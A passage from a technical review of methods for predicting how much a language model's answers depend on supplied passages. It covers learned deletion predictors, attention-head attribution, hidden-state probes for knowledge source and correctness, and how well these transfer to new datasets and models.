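Knot can beat a method that makes 193 calls to the model because it was trained to predict the effect of deleting several units together. Leave-one-out and Shapley values score single units, so those scores have to be combined in some way to predict the effect of deleting a set. One extra run is enough to measure the effect of one particular deletion directly. Knot saves computation when there are many sets to compare or many questions to process. For finding the most influential single units, Tong and colleagues treat the methods that actually delete text and rerun the model as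 the reference, and claim only that Knot does best among methods that make no calls to it.

They then removed parts of Knot and trained it again.

| Version | Average error | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full Knot | 0.211 | 0.699 |
| Without rank head and its losses | 0.212 | 0.685 |
| Without gate | 0.224 | 0.694 |
| Without text features | 0.242 | 0.637 |
| Without latent factors | 0.244 | 0.604 |

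Removing the set encoder also made the predictions worse, so comparing the units with one another helps. The simple text features matter nearly as much as the latent factors, even though the encoder has already read the same text. The number of factors has little effect on the average error. Two factors give a slightly lower error than 30, but weaker correlations. Two factors can hardly represent the separate pieces of evidence in a dozen units, so much of what Knot learns must be coarser than individual pieces of evidence.

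### Copies and the noisy-OR formula

Tong and colleagues say that the latent factors capture redundancy and substitutability. The formula handles one kind of overlap well. In the football example, where one passage gives the home side's goals and the other gives the visitors', deleting either passage ruins the answer and deleting both does no further harm. If each passage fully covers the same factor, noisy-OR correctly predicts 1 for deleting either passage or both.

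When the context contains two copies of a fact, deleting one has no effect, but deleting both has an effect of 1. Noisy-OR can't produce this pattern, because the coverage of a pair is never more than the sum of its members' coverage. If Knot predicts 0.05 for each copy, it can predict at most 0.10 for the two together. The set encoder may well recognise the copies, but Knot's predictions will still be too high for at least one copy or too low for the pair.

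The difficulty comes from applying the formula to the deleted units. *MaxShapley* applies a similar idea to the remaining sources, counting each key point in the answer as supported to the degree that the best remaining source supports it. With two copies, this rule correctly predicts that deleting one leaves the support intact and deleting both removes it. But it fails on the football question. If the two scores are key points of equal weight, it predicts a loss of one half when one passage is deleted, but the total is in fact lost.

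Knot's calibration exponent γ, which is the same for all questions, could also help. Raising coverage to a power above 1 shrinks small values proportionally more than large ones, so the predicted effect of deleting a pair can exceed the sum of the predicted effects of deleting each member alone. The table shows noisy-OR's best fit to the true pattern when both copies cover the same factor. For each γ, the copies' coverage is set to minimise the total squared error of the predictions for the two single deletions and the pair.

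| γ | Coverage by each copy | Predicted effect of deleting one | Predicted effect of deleting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| True effect | | 0 | 1 |

Even an exponent of 5 leaves large errors. The exponent works better if the copies cover different factors, so that their coverage adds up. With coverage of 0.5 each and γ = 3, the predicted effect is 0.125 for one copy and 1 for both. But if two unrelated passages each have an effect of 0.125 and a joint effect of 0.25, Knot can fit them with the same exponent only by making them overlap heavily, with a joint coverage of 0.63. The factors would then mean the reverse of what they are supposed to, because copies would need separate factors and unrelated passages would need shared ones.

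In the long-document experiment by Yuan and colleagues, where a fact had a copy, covering every known copy changed between 3 and 7.5 times as many answers as covering only the marked place, depending on the model. A pair's coverage is at most double that of one member, so the exponent γ can multiply the effect by at most 2^γ. If each fact had exactly one copy and both copies mattered equally, γ would have to be at least 1.6 for one model and 2.9 for another to reproduce these averages. Individual answers are harder to reproduce, because for about half of them, covering the marked place had no effect but covering all the copies changed the answer.

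The version of Knot without latent factors can represent copies. It gives each unit a score and each pair an interaction, so two copies could score 0 each with an interaction of 1. It still did worse than the full version. This supports noisy-OR for predicting these particular labels, which come from units that Tong and colleagues had already lightly de-duplicated, but it doesn't show that noisy-OR captures substitutes. A direct test would take pairs of known copies and compare Knot's predictions with the measured effects of removing each copy alone and both together.

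### How much comes from recognising the dataset

The correlation of 0.699 is for all five datasets combined, and their average sensitivities differ widely. The last column below is calculated by applying the stated formula to the averages that Tong and colleagues report for loss of correctness and answer change.

| Dataset | Test labels | Printed mean sensitivity | Mean according to the formula |
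|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 4,000 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| HotpotQA | 3,546 | 0.654 | 0.653 |
| MMLU | 4,144 | 0.309 | 0.116 |
| TruthfulQA | 792 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| MedQA | 1,788 | 0.208 | 0.208 |

A predictor that recognised the dataset and nothing else would already do fairly well, since it could give every SQuAD deletion a high value and every MedQA deletion a low one. How well can be estimated from the printed figures, although the calculation is not in the paper. If the predictor always outputs the dataset's mean, its Pearson correlation with the labels is

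correlation = standard deviation of the dataset means / standard deviation of all labels

The dataset means, weighted by the number of labels, have a standard deviation of 0.21. Knot's Pearson correlation of 0.716 and root-mean-square error of 0.313 imply that the standard deviation of all labels is at most 0.313 / √(1 − 0.716²), or about 0.45. Predicting each label from its dataset's mean would therefore give a correlation of roughly 0.47.

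MMLU's printed mean is 0.19 higher than the formula gives, while the other four means agree with the formula to within rounding. The gap is nearly the same in MMLU's training and development data, so a misprint in one cell is unlikely. Perhaps the MMLU labels were calculated differently. If the MMLU mean were 0.116, the standard deviation of the means would be 0.27 and the correlation about 0.60.

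The average error can be checked without estimating any spread. A predictor that outputs 1 for every deletion on SQuAD and HotpotQA and 0 for every deletion on the other three datasets has an average error of 0.295 using the printed MMLU mean, or 0.239 using the mean from the formula. The best text baseline has an average error of 0.277, and Knot has 0.211. This crude rule would do much worse than Knot on root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors.

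Knot can easily distinguish the datasets by the style of their questions and by the number of units, which is one of its text features. Every MedQA test question has nine units, and SQuAD and HotpotQA questions usually have twelve.

Knot's predictions reflect more than the differences between datasets. If Knot predicts every dataset's mean correctly, its overall results imply a correlation within datasets of about 0.5 to 0.6, depending on which MMLU mean is right. Some of that correlation may come from the kind of deletion. In the training data, average sensitivity is 0.716 when units from several sources are deleted together and 0.044 when the control units are deleted. Knot may have learned that excerpts from the passage matter more than generated subquestions, which is true and useful but falls far short of identifying which fact a particular answer depends on. Answers to questions about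 a passage do depend more on the context than answers to exam questions, so the difference between datasets is real, but a user who supplied the documents would usually know which kind of question they were asking. Comparing Knot's correlation within each dataset with that of a baseline given the type and number of deleted units would show what Knot adds.

### What the MMLU labels measure

MMLU has the most labels of the five datasets, and its labels are the hardest to interpret. Tong and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that the question-answering model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, answers correctly with all units. On the MMLU questions in the test data, the model is right 86% of the time after they delete some of the units and 0.8% of the time with no units.

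That last figure is near zero because Tong and colleagues count an abstention or an "unsupported output" as wrong when there are no units. Lack of knowledge can't explain it, since guessing among four options would score about 25%. Qwen, the developer, reports that this model scores 93.3% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and 85.3% on the harder MMLU-Pro. Tong and colleagues describe the run as a check on whether the model relies on the supplied knowledge, but a score near zero mostly shows that the model declined to answer or that the rule rejected its answer.

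The label doesn't use the run without context, so that run doesn't distort the training data directly, but it does suggest how the model behaves under these prompts. A few remaining units are usually enough for a correct answer, although the units contain the answer's wording for only 39% of MMLU questions. The model probably often answers from memory when it has some context and abstains when it has none. As in the earlier example of a model told to decline when the context lacks the answer, the context then lets the model answer but doesn't supply the fact.

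Partial deletions may sometimes have the same effect. On all three multiple-choice datasets, the average loss of correctness is higher than the average answer change, by 0.04 on MMLU and 0.06 on the other two, even though a model that goes from the right option to a wrong one has changed its answer. One explanation is that an abstention counts as a wrong answer but not as a changed one. An abstention would then be labelled 0.4, and Knot would be learning to predict a mixture of lost facts and refusals. Labels that recorded abstentions separately would avoid this.

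### Screening for wrong answers

Tong and colleagues also tested whether Knot can help find wrong answers. For each question, they take the two units that Knot scores highest and run the question-answering model without these two, then with only these two. The risk score is

risk = ½ × drop + ½ × (1 − sufficiency)

where drop is how much the answer deteriorates without the two units, and sufficiency is the quality of the answer when the model has nothing else. An answer is risky if it depends on two units that do not support it by themselves. Among the tenth of questions with the highest risk, 70% of the answers were wrong, compared with 21% overall.

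That tenth seems to have contained only about ten questions, because every method but one has an error rate in its riskiest tenth that is a multiple of 10%. The exception is the language-model ranking, which lost some questions because the ranking model did not follow the required format. Its rates of 66.7% and 44.4% are six and four out of nine. The overall rates also fit, since 21.0% is 21 out of 100 and 21.1% is 19 out of 90. So Knot probably found seven wrong answers out of ten, and the decision trees found six. A standard 95% interval for seven out of ten runs from about 40% to 89%.

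The screen is weaker over all the questions, with an AUC of 0.677 (0.5 is chance). The decision trees reach 0.717 with the same risk formula, the language-model ranking reaches 0.765, and Shapley values with four samples reach 0.769. Of the eight methods compared, only a standard keyword-search score does worse than Knot.

The screen also loses Knot's main advantage, which is that it chooses the two units without calling the question-answering model. The risk score needs two more runs of that model for every answer, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge when they call it an evaluation-time audit. The score may also need the correct answer. If "quality" means correctness against the reference answer, as in the training labels, nobody could calculate the score for a new question, and a practical version would have to compare the answers with one another instead.

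Another mismatch is that Knot was trained only on questions the model answered correctly, while the screen is meant to find questions the model answered incorrectly. A wrong answer may come from a misleading passage, but Knot's training data includes such passages only where they didn't mislead the model.

### One model and five familiar datasets

All of these results concern a single question-answering model, which also wrote the generated units and produced the labels. Because Knot's only input is text, it would give identical predictions for a model that had learned the capital of Germany and one that had not. Using it for another model means running new removal tests and retraining Knot, as Tong and colleagues propose.

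The test questions were not in Knot's training data, but they came from the same five datasets and were built in the same way from the same kinds of units. Tong and colleagues did not hold out a whole dataset for testing. If Knot relies on each dataset's average sensitivity, its accuracy could fall sharply on company documents or legal questions, because it has not learned an average for them. Knot also cannot determine from the text what a particular model has already learned, since that requires access to the model.

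## Predicting context use from attention and hidden states

If one model has learned the capital of Germany and another has not, their internal activations will differ even when given the same question and passages. Some methods for predicting context dependence use these activations directly. This takes little extra computation because the model already computes them to generate its answer.

Most current language models are *transformers*, which process text in a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a *hidden state*, a list of numbers representing what the model has computed at that token so far. Each layer also has several *attention heads*, each with its own attention weights.

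### Learning which attention heads to use

Averaging the attention weights of all heads is an old way to guess which text influenced an answer. It works well for some models and badly for others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which learns how much to rely on each head. In the paper's example, Phi-3.5-mini is given a report of an American football game and generates a statement that Neil Rackers kicked field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. During this generation, one head in layer 19 gives high weights to those three distances in the report, while two other heads do so for unrelated text.

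AT2 scores a unit s in two steps:

attention(l, h, s) = average, over the answer's tokens, of the total weight that head h in layer l gives to s

score(s) = sum over all l and h of θ(l, h) × attention(l, h, s)

Here θ(l, h) is the learned coefficient of one head. Suppose a model had only two heads. While it writes "Berlin", head A gives 0.6 of its weight to passage 1 and 0.1 to passage 2, and head B gives 0.2 to passage 1 and 0.5 to passage 2. A plain average gives the passages similar scores, 0.4 and 0.3. With coefficients of 2 for head A and 0.1 for head B, the weighted sums are 1.22 and 0.25.

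Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from removal tests on 2,000 training examples. For each example, they computed the probability of the original answer given each of 32 random subsets of the context, as ContextCite does, but with single tokens as the units. They removed tokens by setting the attention to them to zero, so the remaining tokens kept their positions. They then trained the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the logit of that probability.

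Training AT2 takes about 64,000 passes through the model, as many as ContextCite would need for 2,000 answers with 32 subsets of the context each. After that, AT2 can attribute a new answer without removing any of the context. On Llama-3.1-8B, this took less than half the time of a single pass, even when AT2 had to recompute attention weights that the software had not stored.

AT2's training rewards correlation within each example, and correlation doesn't depend on scale. If passage 1 matters more than passage 2 for two answers, both answers can get the same scores, even if one changes completely without passage 1 and the other hardly changes. AT2 therefore estimates how the effect is divided among the units but, unlike Knot, isn't trained to estimate the size of the effect. The two main measures that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use to evaluate AT2 don't detect errors in size, because multiplying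 all of an answer's scores by ten leaves both measures unchanged. One extra run without the context would measure the total effect.

### How AT2 performs on other tasks

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained one version of AT2 on examples from each test task and another on a general dataset. For answers based on documents, the general dataset came from Dolly 15k, a collection of varied instructions, and included only examples with a context. They tested both versions on news summaries and three question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO), using 400 examples from each.

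The general version did about as well as the task-specific one. Both beat average attention and a gradient-based method, and were comparable to fitting a new ContextCite model to each answer using many subsets of the context. This held for Llama-3.1-8B and for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. The coefficients also worked for whole sentences, although they were learned by removing only single tokens.

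Dolly's examples with a context cover summarization, information extraction and question answering, so they resemble the test tasks. The training and test tasks differed more in a second experiment, which used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. This model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and the units included the sentences of that chain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained the general version on exam problems in law, logic and mathematics, then tested it on questions about paragraphs and on survey questions about world affairs. It again did about as well as the task-specific version.

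These results show good transfer between tasks, but they concern how the effect is divided among units, which may transfer more easily than the size of the effect. A head that copies names from a passage could be useful on every dataset, but average sensitivity differs greatly between exam questions and questions about a passage. The coefficients are also specific to each language model. The largest ones are mostly in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but are spread more evenly in the other two models, so the removal tests have to be repeated for each new model.

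AT2 can also improve answers. HotpotQA gives the model several passages, only two of which are relevant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and generated the answer again. On 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than selecting passages by average attention or by ContextCite with 32 subsets. They used the version of AT2 trained on HotpotQA, so the result isn't evidence of transfer.

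*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images. For each image region, it averages each head's attention from the generated text, which gives 1,152 numbers in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. A trained estimator uses these averages to predict the effect of blocking the region. Like Knot, the estimator learns only from examples that the model answered correctly, so it may be less accurate on the errors that users most want to understand.

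Like ContextCite, AT2 adds up the scores of individual units, so it has the same difficulty when the context repeats a fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights don't capture interactions between tokens, and that attention contributes to the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to text relevant to both, though it will output only one of them.

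### Probes trained on contradictions

AT2 learns from tests that remove parts of the context, so it predicts which parts the answer depends on. Other researchers train probes to identify which source the model used, which requires examples where the source is known.

One way to get such examples is to make the context contradict the model's knowledge. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) first had a model complete a statement such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of". They took its completion as its parametric knowledge, whether or not it was true. They then put a false version of the statement, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", before the incomplete one and had the model complete it again. They labelled the answer as coming from the context if the model wrote "Japan", and from memory if it repeated its original completion.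 They discarded all other answers.

Tighidet and colleagues trained linear probes on four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. They sorted the statements into eight groups, such as religion, media and geography, and tested each group with a probe trained on the other seven. The best average accuracy was 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. This was for Pythia-1.4B, using activations at the end of the phrase before the answer. As a control, they trained probes on the first token of the prompt, which comes before the contradiction, and these scored about 50%.

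The 87% is the best result from many combinations of model, layer and position. Some accuracies had a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points across different random samples of the more common class. The probes may also have relied partly on how familiar the subject was, because models answered from memory more often when the subject was common in a large collection of training text. The first-token control doesn't rule this out, since the first token is often only a fragment of the subject's name.

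Tighidet and colleagues list as a more general limitation that they trained their probes only on contexts that contradict what the model learned in training, whereas most supplied documents agree with that knowledge or add to it.

### Making a model recall or read

Brink, Boer and Ulmer built the AttriWiki dataset to avoid contradictions. They describe it in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. The aim is to leave the model only one possible source for each answer. They built a separate version for each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, as follows:

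1. Take passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and pick up to three names from each.
2. Test whether the model can produce each name without seeing it, using a dialogue, a question and the passage cut off just before the name. A single success makes the name "known".
3. For a known name, delete every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to recall it.
4. For an unknown name, leave it in the passage, so the model has to read it. Delete a different name, so that both kinds of passage have been edited.
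5. Add an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", and record the model's hidden states as it completes the sentence.

GPT-4o-mini picks the names and edits the passages, and no person labels the examples. Each model's dataset has between 24,000 and 27,000 of them.

The main probe is a *layer-weighted logistic regression*. It blends the hidden states of one token across all layers, then converts the blend into a probability that the model recalled the name:

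blend = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L

p(recall) = σ(w · blend + b)

Here h₁ to h_L are the hidden states after layers 1 to L. The layer weights α₁ to α_L are positive and add up to 1, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training fits the layer weights together with w and b. The training and test examples come from separate sets of articles.

The scores below are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and counts both classes equally. A perfect score is 1. Each range covers the three models.

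| Probe | At the first token of the answer | At the last token of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the final layer only | 0.84 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Layer-weighted logistic regression | 0.91–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Layer-weighted neural network | 0.92–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 |

Using all the layers helps much more than making the classifier more complex. The layer-weighted regression relies mostly on layers somewhat above the middle. The 0.96 score is possible only after the model has written the name, but scores above 0.9 are possible from the first token. Classifiers given only the passage text reach 0.65 to 0.68, so simple wording cues don't account for most of the accuracy.

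### Use or availability

Brink and colleagues tested the probes, without retraining, on two question sets outside AttriWiki. They kept only the SQuAD questions that the model could not answer without the paragraph, so every answer should come from the context. WebQuestions has no passages, so every answer should come from memory. The layer-weighted regression identified the source correctly for 94% to almost 100% of the SQuAD questions and 97% to 99.9% of the WebQuestions questions.

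These high scores don't establish transfer, because each dataset contains only one class. A rule that answered "context" whenever the prompt contained a passage would score 100% on both. Brink and colleagues therefore ran three further tests with SQuAD questions that the model could answer from memory. The first test paired questions with an irrelevant paragraph. The second, the decoy test, used an unrelated paragraph that contained the words of the correct answer. The third kept each question's own paragraph, so that either memory or the paragraph was enough to answer it.

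The table gives the results of the layer-weighted regression at the first token. Decoy accuracy is calculated as if recall were the correct label for every answer in that test. The accuracy of 0.724 on Llama-3.1-8B therefore means that the probe attributed about 28% of the answers to the context.

| Test | Can the model recall the answer? | Are the answer's words in the passage? | Share assigned to the context |
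|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions, no passage | Assumed | No passage | 0.1–3% |
| SQuAD, own paragraph | No | Yes | 94–99.7% |
| Irrelevant paragraph | Yes | Not deliberately | 8% |
| Decoy paragraph | Yes | Yes | about 28% |
| Own paragraph, either source sufficient | Yes | Yes | 87% |

The probe classified 92% of the answers given with irrelevant paragraphs as recalled, so it doesn't simply detect the presence of a passage. The decoys show that it doesn't simply detect the answer's words either, though the words do affect it. The neural network did much worse on the decoys, at 0.541. Its gain of about one point on AttriWiki apparently came from learning shortcuts. In the last test, the probe attributed most answers to the context even though the model knew them, so it doesn't just detect facts the model knows.

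Another possible explanation for every row is that the probe detects whether the passage supports an answer to the question, regardless of whether the model used the passage. In AttriWiki, the passage supports the answer in every "context" example and in no "recall" example, so the probe cannot learn to distinguish support from use from these examples. Brink and colleagues interpret the 87% as a sign that models prefer the context when both sources are available. That is plausible, but the figure comes from the probe itself, and no independent label shows which source the model used. Afendulev and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they asked models to name their source. Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, also warn that a detector can separate good answers from bad ones without using the context.

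The decoy result is also hard to interpret. A model might take the answer's words from an unrelated paragraph, in which case "context" would be the right label. Brink and colleagues didn't check that the random paragraphs were irrelevant in meaning.

Passages that contradict what the model learned in training would provide a better test. If a passage says that the capital of Germany is Munich, it supports an answer whether the model writes "Munich" or "Berlin", so a probe that only detected support would give the same output in both cases. The earlier probes by Tighidet and colleagues did distinguish such cases to some extent, which suggests that activations contain some information about whether the model used the passage. Applying the AttriWiki probe to the same prompts would show whether that probe captures this information.

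Labels can also come from publication dates. To study reliance on memory, *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) divides Wikipedia passages by date into those inside and outside the training data. Like the labels Trinh and colleagues used, these labels indicate what a model may have learned but not which source it used.

### Wrong sources and wrong answers

Brink and colleagues also compared the probe's judgements with whether the answers were correct. They used questions the model knew the answer to, paired with an irrelevant paragraph, where it should rely on memory, and questions it didn't know the answer to, paired with a relevant paragraph, where it should rely on the context.

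Errors were up to about 70% more common when the probe indicated that the model had used an irrelevant paragraph instead of memory, and about 30% more common when it indicated that the model had used memory instead of a relevant paragraph. These increases are relative, so if 20% of answers were wrong with the right source, a 70% increase would raise that to 34% and a 30% increase would raise it to 26%.

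Some of this link follows from the design, because an irrelevant paragraph seldom contains the right answer, so a model that takes its answer from one will usually be wrong. The probe may also respond to signs of confusion that accompany errors, so the comparison doesn't prove that changing the source would correct the answer. The model also made many errors when the source was right.

The probe has practical limits too. It was built for answers that contain a specific name, and Brink and colleagues say it struggles with more natural text. Each language model needs its own probe, and training the model further may require collecting new data for the probe.

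### Predicting correctness and the quality of the context

An answer can be wrong whatever its source, so other researchers try to predict correctness directly. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) had six models answer questions from MMLU and the trivia dataset TriviaQA without any context. They used random forests, which are classifiers made of many decision trees, to predict whether each answer was correct.

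The classifiers used the hidden state of the first answer token, from the best layer for each model, and averaged 74% accuracy on both datasets. The models usually answered most of the questions correctly, so always predicting the more common outcome would average 63% on TriviaQA and 62% on MMLU. For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, the classifier scored 78.5%, compared with 73.5% for this rule.

Another set of features came from the *logit lens*, which converts the hidden state at each layer into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. With these features, the AUC on TriviaQA ranged from 0.75 to 0.85. Asking the models for a confidence score usually did worse, but when Llama 3 8B rated its confidence after answering trivia questions, its ratings reached 78.9% accuracy, slightly above the 78.2% from the logit lens.

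*No Answer Needed* found that probes can predict whether a model's answer will be correct from activations recorded after it reads the question but before it writes anything. Probes trained on trivia also worked on other sets of knowledge questions. An accurate probe of this kind can therefore reflect only how likely the model is to know the answer, not how it used a passage.

Liu and colleagues studied context in a separate experiment on TriviaQA. Each question came with a correct document, a version with the right answer replaced by a wrong one, and an unrelated document. They combined two internal measures:

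Ψ = ECS − λ × PKS

The external context score (ECS) measures how similar the answer's hidden states are to those of the context tokens that get the most attention. The parametric knowledge score (PKS) measures how much the model's feed-forward layers change its predictions. These layers process each token separately, and researchers often think models store facts in them. The constant λ puts the two scores on the same scale.

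The table shows how often each measure was higher with the correct document than with the other one, averaged over four models.

| Measure | Correct above altered | Correct above unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after giving an answer | 20% | 66% |
| Stated confidence, without giving an answer | 21% | 79% |
| Ψ, from internal activations | 79% | 84% |
| Probability of the right answer | 85% | 77% |

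Stated confidence can score below 50% because ties count as failures. The measure in the last row requires knowing the right answer, which isn't possible for a new question, so Ψ is more useful in practice. It distinguishes altered documents from correct ones far better than the models' own confidence scores.

Liu and colleagues interpret a higher Ψ as stronger reliance on the context, but the results with altered documents cast doubt on this. Llama 3 8B answered only 36% of questions correctly with these documents, compared with 71% without a document, so it was evidently relying on the altered documents. Yet Ψ was usually lower for them than for correct ones. Perhaps Ψ partly measures whether a document agrees with what the model has learned. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of documents for the same question, but did not test whether Ψ shows, for a single answer, if the model used the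 document or needed it.

### Why a source probe and a removal test can disagree

When either the context or the model's memory was enough to answer a question, the AttriWiki probe attributed 87% of answers to the context. Brink and colleagues had selected these questions because the model answered them correctly without the paragraph. Where the model was also correct with the paragraph, a test that removes the paragraph and checks only correctness would give a sensitivity of zero. If the probe is accurate, both results are true, because the model read an answer it could also have recalled. This overdetermined case could be very common when documents contain well-known facts.

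A source probe can also indicate memory when the answer depends on the passage. Suppose a passage describes a famous novel without naming its author, and the prompt ends with "The author of this novel is named". The model has to recall the name, so the probe should indicate memory. But without the passage, the model could not identify the novel, and its answer would probably change. Some of AttriWiki's recall examples may work this way, because their passages supply details that help identify the missing name. The same disagreement appears when a passage affects only whether the model answers or refuses.

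| Probe indicates | Answer without the passage | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Changes | The model read the answer and could not replace it |
| Context | Stays the same | The model read the answer but could also recall it |
| Memory | Changes | The passage identified the subject or led the model to answer instead of refusing |
| Memory | Stays the same | The model recalled the answer and did not need the passage |

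Trinh and colleagues describe a related distinction between the contribution of a passage's text and that of the knowledge in it. A removal test measures only the text's contribution.

Predictors that use activations can measure different things, depending on how they are trained. AT2 uses attention weights but learns from tests that remove parts of the context, so its scores estimate how much the answer needs each part. The AttriWiki probe learns from examples where only one source was meant to be available, so its output estimates which source the answer came from. *Tokengeist* (2026) similarly distinguishes influence that passes through attention from what it calls counterfactual necessity, which ContextCite measures. In its tests on long conversations between users and AI agents, both kinds of score could recover chains of dependence between messages. Attention scores were better at finding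 the exact place within a message and at tracing information back to where it first appeared. They also needed one call per score, compared with 64 passes for ContextCite.

A disagreement can also mean that one of the methods is wrong, and the table doesn't show when. Editing the passage, as in the Munich example, provides some independent evidence. Suppose the probe indicates that the model used the context, but the answer stays the same when the passage is deleted. If the answer changes to match an edited passage, the model was probably reading an answer it also knew. If it doesn't, the probe's result is more doubtful.

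## Tests on tasks the predictor was not trained on

A company that wants to know which of its documents an answer depends on will rarely have run removal tests on them. It needs a predictor that works after training on other data. How much to expect depends on what differs between training and use, and there are four grades of transfer:

1. New questions from the same datasets.
2. A new dataset of the same kind, such as a second set of questions about passages.
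3. A new kind of task, such as summaries of contracts for a predictor trained on trivia.
4. A new language model, which may come with any of the other changes.

The table shows how far the tests of the three main predictors from the last two sections went.

| Predictor | New questions | New dataset of the same kind | New kind of task | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knot | Yes | No | No | No, needs retraining |
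| AT2 | Yes | Yes, for dividing the effect among units | Yes, in one experiment with the same limit | No, needs new coefficients |
| AttriWiki probe | Yes | Inconclusive, one class per dataset | No | No, needs a new probe |

AT2 has the best record, but its scores don't estimate the size of the total effect. Knot does estimate it, but Tong and colleagues tested Knot only on familiar datasets.

Researchers have measured transfer in more detail for probes that predict whether a question lacks the information needed to answer it, or whether the model will answer correctly. These properties are related to sensitivity to removal but differ from it, since a model can lack information or be wrong without its answer depending on any passage. But the probes are linear classifiers trained on hidden states, much like the AttriWiki probe, so their results show how such classifiers can behave on unfamiliar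 data.

### Detecting missing information

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes to detect unanswerable questions. They used two datasets for each of three reasons that a question may have no answer. The unanswerable questions in the maths sets, SUM and UMWP, omit something, such as a quantity. SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue are *extractive* sets, meaning that the answer, if there is one, appears in the passage. Their unanswerable questions come with a passage that omits the answer. The unanswerable questions in SelfAware and KUQ have no known answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?"

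The study tested six models from four families, with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Each probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe was trained on one dataset, then applied to the others without adjustment. The table gives the range of AUC across the six models, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training and test data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, averaged for each model | 0.94–0.98 |
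| One maths set to the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| One extractive set to the other | 0.77–0.90 |
| Between maths and SQuAD 2.0 | 0.38–0.94 |
| Between maths and MuSiQue | 0.17–0.90 |
| SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Transfer was fairly good between datasets that lacked information for the same reason, and uneven otherwise. The AUC of 0.17 is far worse than guessing, because the probe gave most answerable questions higher scores than unanswerable ones. Transfer also depended on the layer. AUCs between maths and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 at the layer that worked best for four of the datasets, but fell as low as 0.38 at the layer chosen using all six.

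Before the first run, Kamiński and colleagues set a criterion for *dissociation*, meaning that the probes transfer too poorly to count as detecting one common signal. A model met it if its average cross-dataset AUC was 0.65 or less, or at least 0.20 below its within-dataset average. Four of the six models met it, two of them narrowly. All six met it when the layer was chosen using the training dataset alone, as it must be when the new task has no labels.

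A predictor can succeed on a second dataset because its questions are worded like those in the first. A classifier that used only weighted word counts scored 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ, and 0.89 to 0.91 when trained on one and tested on the other. Both datasets take their answerable questions from factual quizzes, while their unanswerable ones were written separately, so the classifier could learn to tell the two groups apart by style. Wording does not explain the results on the other four datasets, where the same classifier scored 44 to 72 points below the probes. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that word counts could predict, transfer from SelfAware to SUM rose above 0.65 in three models. They leave open whether models represent unknowable questions separately from those with missing information.

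The probes' performance fell more when the format changed than when the subject changed. In another test, a simulated user revealed a task over several messages, and the probe had to detect when the model had enough information to begin. At the middle and late layers, where the probes had worked best on single questions, the AUC was between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models. New probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93, so the information was available in the hidden states. But a word-count classifier given only the user's messages did nearly as well, at 0.91.

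### Predicting correct answers

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct. Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B answered factual questions without any context. The questions came from three datasets: TriviaQA; PopQA, which covers famous and obscure subjects; and Kazei's own ConfabQA, which includes obscure facts and events that happened after the models were trained. Kazei trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other two.

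The margin below is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome in the test dataset.

| Model | Average margin within datasets | Average margin on new datasets | Transfers that beat the common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.9 points | 15.2 points | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.1 points | −7.0 points | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.7 points | −1.2 points | 3 of 6 |

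The Llama probes kept 81% of their margin, while the other two models' probes lost all of theirs. Gemma's average is negative because of two severe failures on PopQA. In its other four transfers, Gemma's probes beat always predicting the most common outcome by an average of 8.3 points.

Kazei suggests that training explains the difference. Llama 3's developers describe a stage that teaches the model to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing comparable. Size is a less likely explanation, because a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had nearly the same advantage over text-only classifiers on PopQA as the smaller Qwen model. The comparison cannot separate the effect of this training stage from the effects of other differences between the model families. Whatever the cause, a developer who tested only the Llama model would have been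 badly wrong about the other two.

### Ranking and calibration

A predictor can fail on a new task in two ways. It can put the deletions in the wrong order, or it can order them correctly but give values that are too high or too low. The first is a loss of *ranking* and the second a loss of *calibration*. Suppose we delete four passages in turn on a new task and compare the measured effects with two predictors:

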